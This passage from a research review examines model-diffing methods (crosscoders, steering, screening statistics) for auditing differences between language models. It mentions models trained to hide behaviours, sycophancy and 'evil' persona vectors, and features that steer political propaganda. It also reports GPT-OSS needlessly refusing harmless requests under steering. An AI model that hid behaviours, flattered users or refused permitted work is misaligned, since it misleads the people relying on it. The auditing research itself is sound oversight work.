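
These results suggest, but do not establish, that training created a feature that carries the new skill. The test used only 40 prompts, and the researchers amplified the feature in the model that had already learned to use tools, so they did not show that amplifying it would enable the base model to use them. Amplifying five shared features also raised the score, by 47.5 points. When a penalty was added on the exclusive features, the reconstructed activations supported tool use less well, and the researchers suspect that some of the relevant information moved into the shared part. Shportko and colleagues conclude that the exclusive part works as a filter that concentrates the most model-specific features but does not isolate the whole skill.

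*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* compares six methods of training models on human preferences, using three small models. It sorts shared features by whether training preserved, strengthened, weakened or redirected them. On Llama and Qwen, direct preference optimisation mainly redirected features relevant to the preferences, while odds ratio preference optimisation weakened them. The weakening may partly reflect damage, because odds ratio preference optimisation also reduced Llama's score on a conversation test from 6.33 to 2.12. The same method could have different effects on different models.

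*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* has the most direct measurements of changed use. In on-policy distillation, a small student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. The researchers trained a crosscoder on the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. They developed a method called the swap readout to get separate feature strengths for each version of the student.

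The crosscoder has one encoder for each version of the student, $W_B$ for before and $W_O$ for after, and a third, $W_T$, for the teacher. To read a version $s$, the researchers put its activation $h_s$ in both student positions and leave the teacher's activation $h_T$ in place:

$$a_s = (W_B + W_O)\,h_s + W_T h_T + b.$$

Switching from one version to the other leaves the teacher's term unchanged, so any change in the strengths comes from the student. Leaving one of the student positions empty would be simpler but unreliable, because the two versions' activations are very similar. Training therefore determines the sum of their encoders but leaves the difference between the encoders close to its random starting values.

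In all three student-teacher pairs tested, distillation created no new features in the student and transferred none of the features that only the teacher had. For more than 98% of the student's frequently used features, the activation rate changed by less than 20%. Yet about one in ten of the features active on a given token changed, so distillation altered where features were active more than how often. With one teacher, the largest changes were in features for words that guide a chain of reasoning. A feature for "Wait" became active 35% less often, and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" became active 42% more often, which brought both closer to the teacher's rates.

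These changes also affected performance. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a student on the teacher's answers before distilling it, which raised its average score on mathematics competitions from 18.6% to 21.9%. For a student that skipped this initial training, adding only the changes in feature strength that the training had produced raised the score to 21.3%. Applying the same changes to the wrong features did not help. The improvement therefore depended on which shared features changed, but its exact size is uncertain because there were so few competition problems.

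Other training does seem to create features. The paper contrasts its findings with Shi and colleagues (2026), who trained a model on solutions from a separate, stronger model and found many features specific to the fine-tuned model. The paper's own negative result is also weaker for one of the three teachers, because distillation barely changed that student's predictions. The student's activations changed by only 7% to 12% of their length, so a crosscoder biased towards shared features could have missed a small new one.

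## One comparison counted, from 131,072 features to five findings

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and published the number of features left after each stage, from a dictionary of 131,072 to the five that became the main findings. They trained the crosscoder on an even mix of web pages and chatbot conversations, which they did not select for politics or safety.

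They call their procedure "screen and verify", and it has five steps:

1. They train a DFC, the crosscoder that reserves part of its dictionary for each model.
2. Claude Opus 4.1 labels every feature, and they set aside those that are dead or have a poor detection score.
3. Claude flags the exclusive features that seem related to something harmful.
4. The researchers look through the flagged features and steer with the ones that might matter for behaviour.
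5. They check the features that have a clear effect, using the exclusivity score and ratings of steered answers.

The table gives the number of features left at each stage, with the share that survived from the stage before:

| Stage | Exclusive to Qwen | Share kept | Exclusive to Llama | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the exclusive part | 6,553 | 5% of the dictionary | 6,553 | 5% of the dictionary |
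| Not dead | 5,929 | 90.5% | 5,178 | 79.0% |
| Interpretable | 5,129 | 86.5% | 4,133 | 79.8% |
| Flagged by Claude | 251 | 4.9% | 351 | 8.5% |
| Main findings | 4 | 1.6% | 1 | 0.3% |

Five of the 13,106 exclusive features became main findings, or about one in 2,600. Most of the reduction came in the last two steps. About 71% of the exclusive features were alive and had a good label. Claude flagged 6.5% of those, and the researchers presented 0.8% of the flagged features as main findings.

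About 15% of the exclusive features were dead, compared with 5.0% of the whole dictionary, which implies roughly 4% for the shared part. The dictionary apparently had more exclusive places than training could use.

### What Claude flagged

While labelling each feature, Claude also said whether it was related to potentially harmful content or behaviour, and gave a short reason. The prompt listed discrimination, racism and sexism, censorship, misalignment with human values, deception, jailbreaks, medical misinformation, violence, sexual content and any other concerning pattern. It also included two worked examples, which classed idioms such as "over the moon" as harmless and advice to cut out gluten, dairy or sugar as harmful.

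The prompt doesn't mention a second model, so Claude judged whether a feature sounded harmful, not whether the two models behave differently. It would flag a feature for violent text in either model's exclusive part, but not a real difference in behaviour that sounds harmless. Jiralerspong and Bricken say the flags also cover ideological relevance, but the prompt they print covers it only indirectly, through censorship, bias and the catch-all at the end.

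They then sorted the flagged features by topic:

| Topic | Exclusive to Qwen | Exclusive to Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 60 | 96 |
| Cybersecurity and hacking | 51 | 35 |
| Sexual and adult content | 46 | 141 |
| Other harmful content | 30 | 16 |
| Drugs | 22 | 14 |
| Medical misinformation | 16 | 10 |
| Hate speech and discrimination | 14 | 22 |
| Psychological manipulation | 7 | 7 |
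| Privacy, fraud, the dark web and the environment | 5 | 10 |

Violence, hacking and sexual content make up 63% of the flagged features for Qwen and 77% for Llama. None of the categories is political, so the five main findings are presumably among the 46 features under "other harmful content".

Many of the flagged features have counterparts in the other model, since both exclusive parts contain features for hacking, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, manipulation and jailbreaks. Jiralerspong and Bricken also list explosives, self-harm and cryptocurrency fraud as topics found only in Qwen's part, and child safety, hate speech and environmental damage as topics found only in Llama's. Any chatbot developer would care about all of these topics, and some may not be one-sided, because the researchers' own counts include 14 Qwen features for hate speech and two Llama features for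 fraud. The political features have no such counterparts, as the researchers found no feature for Chinese government positions in Llama's exclusive part and none for American superiority in Qwen's.

They also published 12 features chosen at random from those with the highest exclusivity score, and this sample shows what the rest of the exclusive features are like. Besides hiking trails and leap years, it includes the Django web framework, dowries, the phrase "building material", error messages in code, and the word "into" in descriptions of one thing becoming another. None of the 12 suggests a risk, which is unsurprising because at Claude's overall flagging rate of 6.5%, a sample of 12 would include fewer than one flagged feature on average.

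### From 602 flags to nine features

A person can read 602 labels in an afternoon, but deciding which of them to pursue is harder, and this is the least documented part of the comparison. Jiralerspong and Bricken steered with features whose labels seemed relevant to differences in behaviour, without reporting how many they tried. They describe nine. Five had a clear effect:

- "CCP alignment" (Qwen), for the positions of the Chinese Communist Party
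- Hong Kong's political status (Qwen)
- Taiwan's relations with China (Qwen)
- Chinese loans to developing countries, which critics call "debt trap" diplomacy (Qwen)
- "American exceptionalism" (Llama), the belief that the United States is superior to other countries and has a special mission

The other four features looked just as interesting, but steering with them had no clear effect. Qwen's were about the persecution of the Falun Gong religious movement and the origins of COVID-19. Llama's were about the history of Native Americans and about conservative rhetoric against the media, Democrats and technology companies. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that these features capture details of the broader ones and have little causal role of their own.

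The researchers also had a good idea of what to look for, because *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) had already mapped which topics several models refuse to discuss. The method used there writes the first words of the model's answer, such as the start of a list of forbidden topics, and lets the model continue. Each topic that comes up becomes the starting point for another prompt. To check that a topic is off limits, the model is given six requests about it, and the topic counts as refused if at least half of the attempts fail. On a model whose safety training data is public, the method recovered 83% of the 36 topics the model had learned to refuse.

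When they applied the method to DeepSeek-R1-70B, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, they found that it refused questions about Taiwan and Hong Kong, human rights, the COVID-19 pandemic and censorship, all of which the original Llama model answered. Asking the DeepSeek model to list its forbidden topics had not revealed these. The list overlaps closely with the features that Jiralerspong and Bricken later found in Qwen, and Anthropic cites the earlier result as its reason for comparing a Chinese model with an American one.

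This agreement makes the Qwen findings more believable, since two unrelated methods point to the same subjects in Chinese models. But Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge in the paper that they expected the ideological features because of earlier work, so the comparison did not test whether an auditor without a hint would have picked these features out of 602. Anthropic's post nevertheless presents CCP alignment as an example of the "unknown unknown" that model diffing is designed to catch.

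### Steering the two political features

In these experiments, a strength of 1 is the highest activation that the feature reached on the training text. At +2, the researchers add the feature at twice that level. Negative values push the model's activations in the opposite direction.

Qwen normally declines to discuss the significance of 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. With the CCP alignment feature at +2, it replied that the government's policies had been aimed at stability and national unity. At −1.5, it described protests for political reform, the use of the military and civilian casualties, so the model already had this information. Rager and colleagues observed the same thing in DeepSeek-R1, which gave a detailed account of the protests when made to begin its reasoning with the words "I know that".

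Smaller changes were enough on other subjects. Unsteered Qwen gave the official position when asked about democracy in Hong Kong. At −0.5 it mentioned the prosecution of critics and journalists under the National Security Law and changes to the electoral system that limit pluralism. It normally described Taiwan as self-governing, with a disputed status, but at +0.5 it called Taiwan an inalienable part of China.

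Claude's label for this feature refers to human rights issues, political dissent and the persecution of activists. An auditor who read only the label might have guessed that amplifying the feature would make Qwen more critical of the government, but steering had the opposite effect.

To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 30 questions on sensitive subjects such as Tibet, press freedom and the treatment of government critics. They had Qwen answer each one at 17 steering strengths from −4 to +4, and Claude rated the answers on a scale from 1 (open discussion) through 3 (smooth refusal) to 5 (obvious propaganda). The average rating rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering, and the answers stayed coherent.

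This is good evidence that the feature affects how Qwen talks about China. The scale combines refusals and propaganda, though, so a lower average could mean fewer refusals, less propaganda or both. Claude also didn't rate whether these answers were accurate, so the claim that suppressing the feature makes Qwen more truthful depends on the published examples.

For American exceptionalism, the researchers used another 30 questions, all about the United States, and steering strengths from −10 to +10. When asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement, unsteered Llama listed Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada as candidates. At +0.5, it ranked the United States first in economic power, military power, innovation, human rights and culture. Ratings for American exceptionalism rose steadily with positive steering, and coherence stayed high.

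According to Anthropic, however, suppressing the American feature has no notable effect. Amplifying and suppressing the CCP alignment feature both change what Qwen says, so that feature seems to contribute to Qwen's responses without steering. There is no similar evidence for the American feature. Amplifying it can make Llama boast about the United States, but this doesn't show that Llama boasts more than Qwen in normal use.

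The researchers also checked whether the features might represent propaganda or national pride in general. When they amplified the CCP feature and asked about controversies in other countries, Qwen brought up the Communist Party. When they amplified the American feature at a strength of +4 and asked Llama to describe China, it described the United States instead. Each feature is clearly tied to one country, but a feature that only represented the topic of American power could have the same effect if amplified this much. When asked about India at +10 and Italy at +5, Llama ended up repeating phrases about the world's most powerful military.

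The evidence for the effects of the Hong Kong, Taiwan and debt-trap features is weaker, because it consists of example answers without ratings. The prompt was "What's on your mind?" and the steering strengths were between 1.5 and 3. Qwen generated declarations of loyalty to the country and the principle of "one country, two systems", or praise for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. With the Taiwan feature at +3, it generated a claim to represent the Chinese government, then a claim to be China's only legitimate government. Negative steering produced no interpretable effect for any of the three features.

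### What the features did in the other model

All five features have the maximum exclusivity score of 5, and the rated steering tests seem to confirm that each of the two main ones belongs to only one model. The CCP feature had almost no effect on Llama. The American feature left the rating of Qwen's answers about the United States at 20%, however strongly the researchers steered. That is the lowest possible value, because the percentages are the ratings divided by five and the lowest rating is 1.

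How much this adds depends on which direction they used in the other model, and they do not specify it. If they used the crosscoder's own direction, which is zero there for an exclusive feature, they added a zero vector, which by design has no effect. If they converted the direction with the linear map from the exclusivity score, the test is a real one, but a poor map could also explain the lack of an effect.

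### Five of five and four of five

Anthropic reports that the CCP alignment feature appeared in five out of five runs and American exceptionalism in four. These were not five repetitions of the same experiment. In three of them, the researchers trained the DFC with 5% exclusive parts from different random seeds. In the other two, they made the exclusive parts smaller, with 1% or 3% of the dictionary for each model. They also trained one standard crosscoder for comparison:

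| Main finding | DFC, 1% | DFC, 3% | DFC, 5%, seed 1 | DFC, 5%, seed 2 | DFC, 5%, seed 3 | Standard crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| American exceptionalism | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Debt trap | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Hong Kong | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Taiwan | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |

The CCP feature is clearly the most reliable, having appeared in all five runs, but a feature that appears in only 55% of runs on average would do the same about 5% of the time. The American feature appeared in four of the five runs, but in only two of the three that used the main settings.

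Jiralerspong and Bricken matched features across runs by their labels, and some of the matches are loose. With the second seed, the feature counted as "CCP alignment" was one for authoritarian governments and censorship, particularly under communist regimes. In the 3% run, the feature counted as "American exceptionalism" was labeled as persuasive political rhetoric involving strong claims about American politics and achievements. Steering with each feature would show whether the matched features have the same effect, but the researchers present this part as a qualitative comparison.

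The five main findings all come from the first seed, which was the most productive and yielded all nine of the features described above. The second seed yielded only three features, for CCP alignment, Taiwan and the territorial disputes in the South China Sea. An auditor who had used only the second seed would have reported nothing about American exceptionalism, Hong Kong or Chinese lending.

This doesn't fit well with the claim that the method misses few real differences, which is based on tests with artificial data. On real models, one run evidently misses some differences that another finds. Combining several runs would help, but it would also produce several lists of candidates to check.

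### How the standard crosscoder compares

The standard crosscoder found two relevant features. One was for authoritarian governments and censorship, which the researchers count as CCP alignment. The other was for partisan language in American politics. The researchers ranked each model's features by relative decoder norm, and these two came 1,898th and 6,063rd. An auditor who read only each model's top 1,310 features, the number of places in the 1% DFC, would have missed both.

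That is a fair comparison with the 1% DFC, which found CCP alignment and American exceptionalism within those 1,310 places. But the main DFC has 6,553 places for each model, and an auditor who read that many features from the standard crosscoder would have found both of its relevant features. The main DFC found more features and more specific ones, at least with the first seed. With only one run of the standard crosscoder, it is hard to know how much of that advantage comes from the design and how much from luck.

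Shportko and colleagues have a larger sample, but their test addresses the question only indirectly. They trained 36 DFCs and 12 standard crosscoders on their tool-using model and its base. They replaced the models' activations with each crosscoder's reconstructions and measured how often the models chose the correct tool. The share of correct choices rose by 30.5 percentage points with a DFC and 32.9 with a standard crosscoder in the tool-using model, and by 6.1 and 8.9 points in the base model. A DFC that separated the new skill better should help the base model less. The DFCs did help it less, but the difference could well be due to chance (p = 0.12).

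### GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek

The second comparison was between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a model with the long name DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The two models have activations of different sizes, with 2,880 and 4,096 numbers. The researchers went through the same stages:

| Stage | Exclusive to DeepSeek | Share kept | Exclusive to GPT-OSS | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the exclusive part | 6,533 | 5% of the dictionary | 6,533 | 5% of the dictionary |
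| Not dead | 6,505 | 99.6% | 6,532 | almost 100% |
| Interpretable | 5,376 | 82.6% | 5,455 | 83.5% |
| Flagged by Claude | 185 | 3.4% | 276 | 5.1% |
| Main findings | 1 | 0.5% | 2 | 0.7% |

Only 29 exclusive features were dead, compared with 1,999 in the first comparison. This may be because the settings listed for the second crosscoder let the auxiliary loss revive up to 1,744 dead features at a time, instead of the usual 512, so the drop needn't mean that these models differ in more ways. Otherwise the pattern is similar, with three findings among 461 flagged features and the same topics, such as hacking and sexual content, on both sides.

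The DeepSeek finding is another CCP alignment feature, which Anthropic takes as confirmation that the method finds similar behaviours across models. But the two results are not independent, because both models come from the same base model. DeepSeek made its model by training Qwen3 8B Base on reasoning written by its larger R1 model, according to LM Studio's download page, *DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B GGUF*. The tendency could have come from that base or from DeepSeek's training data, and the comparison can't show which.

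One of the DeepSeek examples also shows that an answer with less propaganda isn't always more truthful. Asked whether China is concealing ecological catastrophes, the unsteered model denied any concealment. At −3, it said that China had been concealing them, then that the concealment was unintentional, and gave no example of a catastrophe. Suppressing the feature seems to have made the model accept the accusation in the question.

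GPT-OSS had a feature that controls whether it refuses to reproduce copyrighted material. It normally refuses to write out song lyrics or the opening of a Harry Potter novel, while the DeepSeek model tries to comply. Jiralerspong and Bricken had not known about this difference beforehand, so it is their best evidence that the method can reveal something unexpected. On 30 requests for copyrighted text, suppressing the feature made GPT-OSS refuse less often. On 30 harmless questions, amplifying it caused needless refusals, such as declining to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright. Steering the DeepSeek model had almost no effect.

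With the refusals suppressed, GPT-OSS invented lyrics for a Taylor Swift song and made mistakes in "Bohemian Rhapsody" rather than reciting the originals, and its answers became much less coherent. The feature seems to control whether the model refuses and to have no role in recalling the text.

The last finding, a "ChatGPT identity" feature in GPT-OSS, is less convincing. Claude labelled it as references to OpenAI as an organisation. Amplifying it made the model mention ChatGPT in answers about photosynthesis or language learning, but only at strengths where the answers had already begun to degrade. At +4, the model kept repeating a sentence saying that it was ChatGPT.

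### What the comparisons cost

Recording the activations for one pair of models took about 24 hours on three H100s, a type of high-end AI chip. Training each crosscoder then took about 24 hours on one H100. Jiralerspong and Bricken report five crosscoders in the final experiments, but their results come from at least seven, six for Llama and Qwen and one for the second pair. For two pairs and seven crosscoders, the total is about 312 chip-hours, or 13 days on one H100. This excludes preliminary experiments and the search for good settings.

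The labels may well have been the more expensive part. Each experiment used roughly 500,000 queries to Claude, or nearly four per feature. An auditor who labelled only the exclusive features would need about 50,000 at the same rate. Repeating the comparison with several seeds would then be much cheaper, although people would still have to choose which of the flagged features to steer with and read the results.

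## Why most differences are not behavioural risks

Suppose an auditor finds a feature for hacking instructions among the 251 that Claude flagged in Qwen's exclusive part. Before she can conclude that Qwen is riskier than Llama, she has to accept six claims:

1. The feature is in the exclusive part because the models differ, and not because the part had room for it.
2. Llama has no matching feature.
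3. Llama doesn't produce the same behaviour with other features.
4. The difference in behaviour matters for safety and counts against Qwen.
5. A model with a feature for a harmful topic tends to do harm.
6. The feature has the same effect in ordinary use as it has under steering.

Each claim can fail even when the ones before it hold. If each were true for 70% of the features that satisfied the earlier claims, a hypothetical but fairly generous rate, all six would be true for only about 12% of the list.

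### The length of the list is a setting

Jiralerspong and Bricken fixed the size of the exclusive parts before training. In their main comparisons, each model got 5% of the dictionary, or about 6,550 places. Training filled most of these places, and almost all of them for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek. The number of exclusive features is therefore a poor measure of how much two models differ. We also can't use it to tell which model has more new features, because both parts are the same size.

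Nobody knows how many exclusive places real models need, and the number presumably varies from pair to pair. Two snapshots of a model taken a week apart should need far fewer than two models from different companies, but a 5% setting gives both pairs the same number.

A simple control would be to train the same crosscoder on a model and an exact copy of it. Every live feature in the exclusive parts would then be a false positive. If the copy filled 4,000 slots and a real comparison filled 5,500, most of those 5,500 features could have appeared without any difference between the models. Jiralerspong and Bricken don't report a control like this. It would probably set the baseline too low for models of different design, since two copies are unusually easy to match, but it would be better than no control. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes more generally that a property researchers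 attribute to the models can come partly from how they trained the dictionary.

### Shared features in the wrong place

Six harmful topics, from hacking to jailbreaks, appeared in both Llama's and Qwen's exclusive parts. The same six appeared on both sides of Jiralerspong and Bricken's second comparison. It is unlikely that both pairs of models really differ on exactly these subjects, so the crosscoder probably failed to match features that the models share.

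Similar labels are weak evidence that two features are the same. In one of these pairs, the DeepSeek feature covers technical terms for hacking tools and the GPT-OSS feature covers instructions for reverse engineering, so they could well be different features. An auditor could check with little extra computation, because the crosscoder already computes the strengths of both features on the same text. If the strengths rise and fall together, the two are probably one shared feature that appears twice. She should also search the shared part. For flagged features with no obvious counterpart, Jiralerspong and Bricken report finding none in the other exclusive part, but acknowledge that the shared part might contain one.

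Barez and colleagues point out that comparing snapshots of a single model can also produce false positives, because a feature's direction can keep drifting after its meaning has settled.

### The same behaviour by another route

Even if Llama really has no counterpart to Qwen's feature for explosives, it may have other mechanisms that make it refuse bomb-building requests just as reliably. Llama and Qwen refuse similar requests on the flagged topics, so at least some of the differences inside the models don't change what users see.

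Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, made two different changes inside one model that might have looked the same to someone who saw only its answers. They trained the model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the resulting state after each move. They then changed its next answer in two ways. A small edit to the internal record of the current state led to the intended next state in 80% of cases, and a standard steering vector did so in 64%. The two changes pointed in largely different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.25, and at most 13% of the steering vector's squared length lay in the part of activation space that held the record.

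According to Barez and colleagues, the components that carry out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm persists, so two snapshots of a model can differ internally but behave alike.

An auditor can easily check whether a difference in a feature affects behaviour by giving both models the same hundred requests, chosen using the feature's label. If the answers don't differ, the feature may still interest a researcher who studies mechanisms, but the auditor has no evidence that one model is riskier.

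### Harmless and protective differences

Many real differences between models have nothing to do with safety. The random sample of features with the highest exclusivity score includes features for the layout of music journalism, connecting words in descriptions of database queries, and practical advice for tourists. If Llama does represent these in its own way, perhaps because of its training text, an auditor would not need to fix anything.

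A feature that only one model has can also count in that model's favour. For a company worried about copyright, the DeepSeek model is riskier than GPT-OSS because it lacks GPT-OSS's copyright refusal feature. A list of features exclusive to a new model will include safeguards it has gained, but an auditor who reads only that list will miss the safeguards the model has lost, which are on the old model's list.

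### Topic and tendency

Claude was instructed to flag a feature if it related to potentially harmful "content/behavior", but harmful content and harmful behaviour are different. A feature for malware could help a model write malware, but the model also needs some representation of malware to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones and refuse them, to explain how to remove a virus, or to summarise a news story about an attack.

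Jiralerspong and Bricken describe many flagged features this way. They find it puzzling that both exclusive parts contain hacking features, because both models should have learned to detect hacking instructions in standard safety training. In the discussion, they call such features safety mechanisms, although their screening counted them as potential harms.

A feature might also have no influence on behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) cites earlier work showing that activations can contain readable information about a variable without it driving the model's choices. When a feature does affect behaviour, its label may not predict how. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), researchers steered with the only tennis feature they had in one layer. At a strength of 1, the model switched from writing about baseball to soccer, and it discussed tennis only at a strength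 of 2.

The auditor has to look at what the model writes to find out how it tends to behave. A malware feature that is active while the model reads a request shows that the model has recognised the subject. It would be more worrying if the feature were active while the model wrote working malware, but the malware itself would then be better evidence than the feature.

### What steering leaves open

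Steering seems to solve this problem, since it reveals what a feature does to the answers. But the researcher chooses the strength, and it may be far from any the feature reaches by itself. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, separate four claims that steering studies tend to run together:

| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Association | The feature is active when the behaviour occurs |
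| Control | Steering with the feature changes the behaviour |
| Sufficiency | Setting the feature to the value it naturally has when the behaviour occurs produces the behaviour |
| Use | Taking that value away weakens the behaviour, or restoring it after an earlier edit brings the behaviour back |

Che and Li tested a published feature of Gemma 2 2B that is active on names the model doesn't know. The published steering method, which adds a vector about twice as long as the activation, raised the share of questions about unknown names that the model declined from 33% to 79%. Che and Li then changed the feature only on the name. Setting the feature near the top of its natural range raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance, while setting it to the value that steering had reached raised the share by 12 points.

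A control suggests that the small effect wasn't a fault of the test. Setting a direction for refusal to its average value on requests the model refuses raised refusals by 29 points. Some features also pass the stricter tests. In the small model Pythia 70M, a set of 147 features for matching verbs to their subjects reproduced about 95% of the natural difference between singular and plural sentences.

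Shih and colleagues found a similar pattern with steering vectors built without a dictionary. In the two settings they tested, the effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change in the activation, while vectors of natural size did almost nothing. Barez and colleagues suggest that a large intervention can mislead because it may affect several features at once, or produce the behaviour through pathways that don't correspond to a clean mechanism.

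By these standards, Jiralerspong and Bricken established control. They added each feature on every token, including those where it would normally be inactive, and they added the American exceptionalism feature at up to ten times its highest natural value. The evidence for Qwen's CCP alignment feature is better, because adding it at half its highest natural value changed some answers.

Negative steering is harder to interpret. Subtracting 1.5 times the feature's highest value pushes it below zero on every token, which never happens naturally, so this differs from switching the feature off. Setting the feature to zero and counting how often Qwen still declines to discuss Tiananmen Square would test more directly whether Qwen uses it.

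If Qwen still declined with the feature switched off, the feature might still contribute to declining. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas of AI assistants, used steering because switching off a single feature rarely changed the behaviour the researchers knew it was tied to, since other features contributed to the same behaviour. Che and Li saw a possible case of this in Llama 3.1 8B. Copying the natural value of a direction for unknown names into questions about known names reproduced 89% of the difference in how often the model declined, but removing the direction eliminated only 7% of it.

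### A base-rate example

Most of the features flagged as risks would be harmless even if the screening were accurate, because real risks are rare. In an invented comparison, 10 of 10,000 candidate features are real behavioural risks. The screening catches 90% of the real risks and wrongly flags 5% of the other features. It therefore flags 9 real risks and about 500 harmless features. A flagged feature has only a 1.8% chance of being a real risk, even though the screening is right about 95% of the candidates.

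The share of real risks that the screening catches is its recall, $r$, and the share of flagged features that are real risks is its precision. If a share $p$ of all candidates are real risks and the false alarm rate is $f$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

The table changes one number of the example at a time:

| Change to the example | Real risks flagged | False alarms | Precision |
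|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| Recall of 100% | 10 | 500 | 2.0% |
| Recall of 50% | 5 | 500 | 1.0% |
| False alarm rate of 1% | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
| False alarm rate of 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 100 real risks | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1 real risk | 0.9 on average | 500 | 0.2% |

Perfect recall hardly improves the list. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but the false alarm rate has to fall to about one in a thousand for half of the flagged features to be real. The example also shows how easily a list like the one for Llama and Qwen can arise, where five of 602 flagged features became main findings. The two lists are only loosely comparable, because the researchers don't report testing all of the other 597 features, and a main finding is not necessarily a risk.

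Further tests can shorten the list quickly. In the original example, a second test with the same error rates would leave about 8 real risks and 25 false alarms, and a third would leave about 7 and 1. Each test misses a tenth of the remaining real risks. The list shrinks this quickly only if the tests' errors are independent, and two tests that both rely on Claude's labels will tend to be wrong about the same features.

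### Whether high recall is worth the false alarms

The argument for what Anthropic calls a "high-recall screening tool" is that later tests can remove false alarms but can't recover a missed feature. The argument is good if checking takes little work and recall is known to be high.

The time needed to check 509 features depends on how thorough each check is. At ten minutes each, they would take one person 85 hours, which a company could easily fit in before a major release. But a thorough check, with new test questions, steering at natural strengths and a comparison with the other model, might take two days per feature, so the whole list would take one person about four years.

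Jiralerspong and Bricken automated the exclusivity score, which requires 66 answers per feature, for samples that began with 3,000 features. But a feature for hiking trails can get the highest possible score, so the score can't be used to identify the risks.

Recall is harder to measure because there is no list of the true differences between real models. The evidence for the DFC's recall comes from artificial data. When researchers plant a change in a model themselves, they can count how often a method finds it. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports success on all 10 altered models in its tests, compared with 6 for an earlier crosscoder variant. But each of those models had only one narrow change, so the figures don't carry over to Llama and Qwen.

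The three runs of the main DFC from different seeds give a rough idea. One can ask how many of the politically relevant features found by the other two runs a given run also found:

| Run | Found by the other two runs | Also found by this run | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Seed 2 | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| Seed 3 | 10 | 4 | 40% |

These numbers are tiny, and some of the matches between runs are loose. The shares may also overestimate recall, since a difference that the method tends to miss will be absent from all three runs. Still, the shares give little reason to assume that a single run catches 90% of the differences that matter.

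Low recall matters most when the auditor finds nothing. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model has a serious new risk, and the screening finds none. If its recall for such a risk is 90%, the chance falls to 9%, but if its recall is 30%, the chance is still 41%. She therefore needs to know the recall to judge how much the result should reassure her.

Jiralerspong and Bricken concede much of this. They write that their lists probably contain false negatives as well as false positives, call for more stable training, and present the method as a first step that complements red-teaming and behavioural tests. That is a fair reply for positive findings, since the copyright feature in GPT-OSS is informative even if the method missed many other differences. But the reply doesn't justify treating a clean result as evidence of safety.

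### Risks that leave no exclusive feature

Even a perfect list of exclusive features would omit some risks. The simplest case is a risk that both models share. If Llama and Qwen are equally likely to write a phishing email when asked, a comparison of their differences will not show that risk.

An update can also add a risk without adding a feature. For example, a bank's chatbot might have features for customers in financial trouble, for questions about loans and for the bank's most expensive loan. After an update, it might activate the expensive-loan feature and recommend that loan whenever a customer in trouble asks about loans. Both versions have all three features, so neither exclusive part contains a feature that would reveal the change.

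A search for changes in shared features might not help much. Suppose the feature for the expensive loan used to be active in 200 of every 10,000 conversations, and is now also active in another 5, where customers in trouble ask about loans. An auditor would hardly notice this 2.5% increase among thousands of features that change for harmless reasons. If the new link lies in a layer after the one that the crosscoder reads, the search won't find even this increase. Yet a tester who posed as an indebted customer could find the problem with one question.

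Other risks may be spread over many features. Suppose an update slightly strengthens 40 shared features, and each change adds 0.1 to the model's score (logit) for a harmful answer. Together they add 4, which multiplies the odds of that answer by about 55. Undoing any one change lowers the odds by only about 10%, so an auditor who tests the features one at a time may dismiss all 40.

Harmful traits in real models seem to be spread out like this. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's experiment with persona vectors, the closest single feature accounts for only 14% of the squared length of the sycophancy vector, 12% for the evil vector and 7% for the hallucination vector.

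The sycophancy result casts some doubt on Anthropic's suggestion that the method might have caught the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Jiralerspong and Bricken made Qwen sycophantic by combining ten features that it shares with Llama. If the GPT-4o update only made the model use such shared features more, the exclusive parts might have contained no sign of it. The method can also work poorly when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, and two successive versions of GPT-4o were probably at least as similar to each other.

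## How feature methods fare against planted differences and simpler methods

Nobody has a full list of the differences between real models, so researchers often test feature methods on model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a hidden behaviour. Several papers did this in 2026, and others examined whether simpler methods would do as well.

### Delta-Crosscoder

Narrow fine-tuning, on a single subject or task, may barely change the activations. Suppose an activation has length 100 and fine-tuning shifts it by 5. A crosscoder that ignores the shift adds 25 to its squared error, which is only 0.25% of the activation's squared length. Training will usually fill the dictionary with features that reduce the error more.

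In *Delta-Crosscoder* (March 2026), Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues make three changes to a BatchTopK crosscoder so that small shifts count for more:

- They designate 20% of the dictionary as shared and let more features be active there than in the other 80%.
- They add a loss term that makes the unshared 80% account for the difference between the two models' activations.
- They have each model answer 100,000 prompts and run every answer through both models, so that some of the training text shows the effects of the fine-tuning.

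If A is the original model, B the fine-tuned one and $U$ the set of unshared features, the extra term is

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert (h^B - h^A) - \sum_{i \in U} f_i\,(d^B_i - d^A_i) \Big\rVert^2.$$

In the example, these features now only have to account for the shift of 5. The term has a weight of only 0.005 in the total loss because larger weights made the reconstruction worse. Kassem and colleagues didn't test the three changes separately, so it is unclear which matters most.

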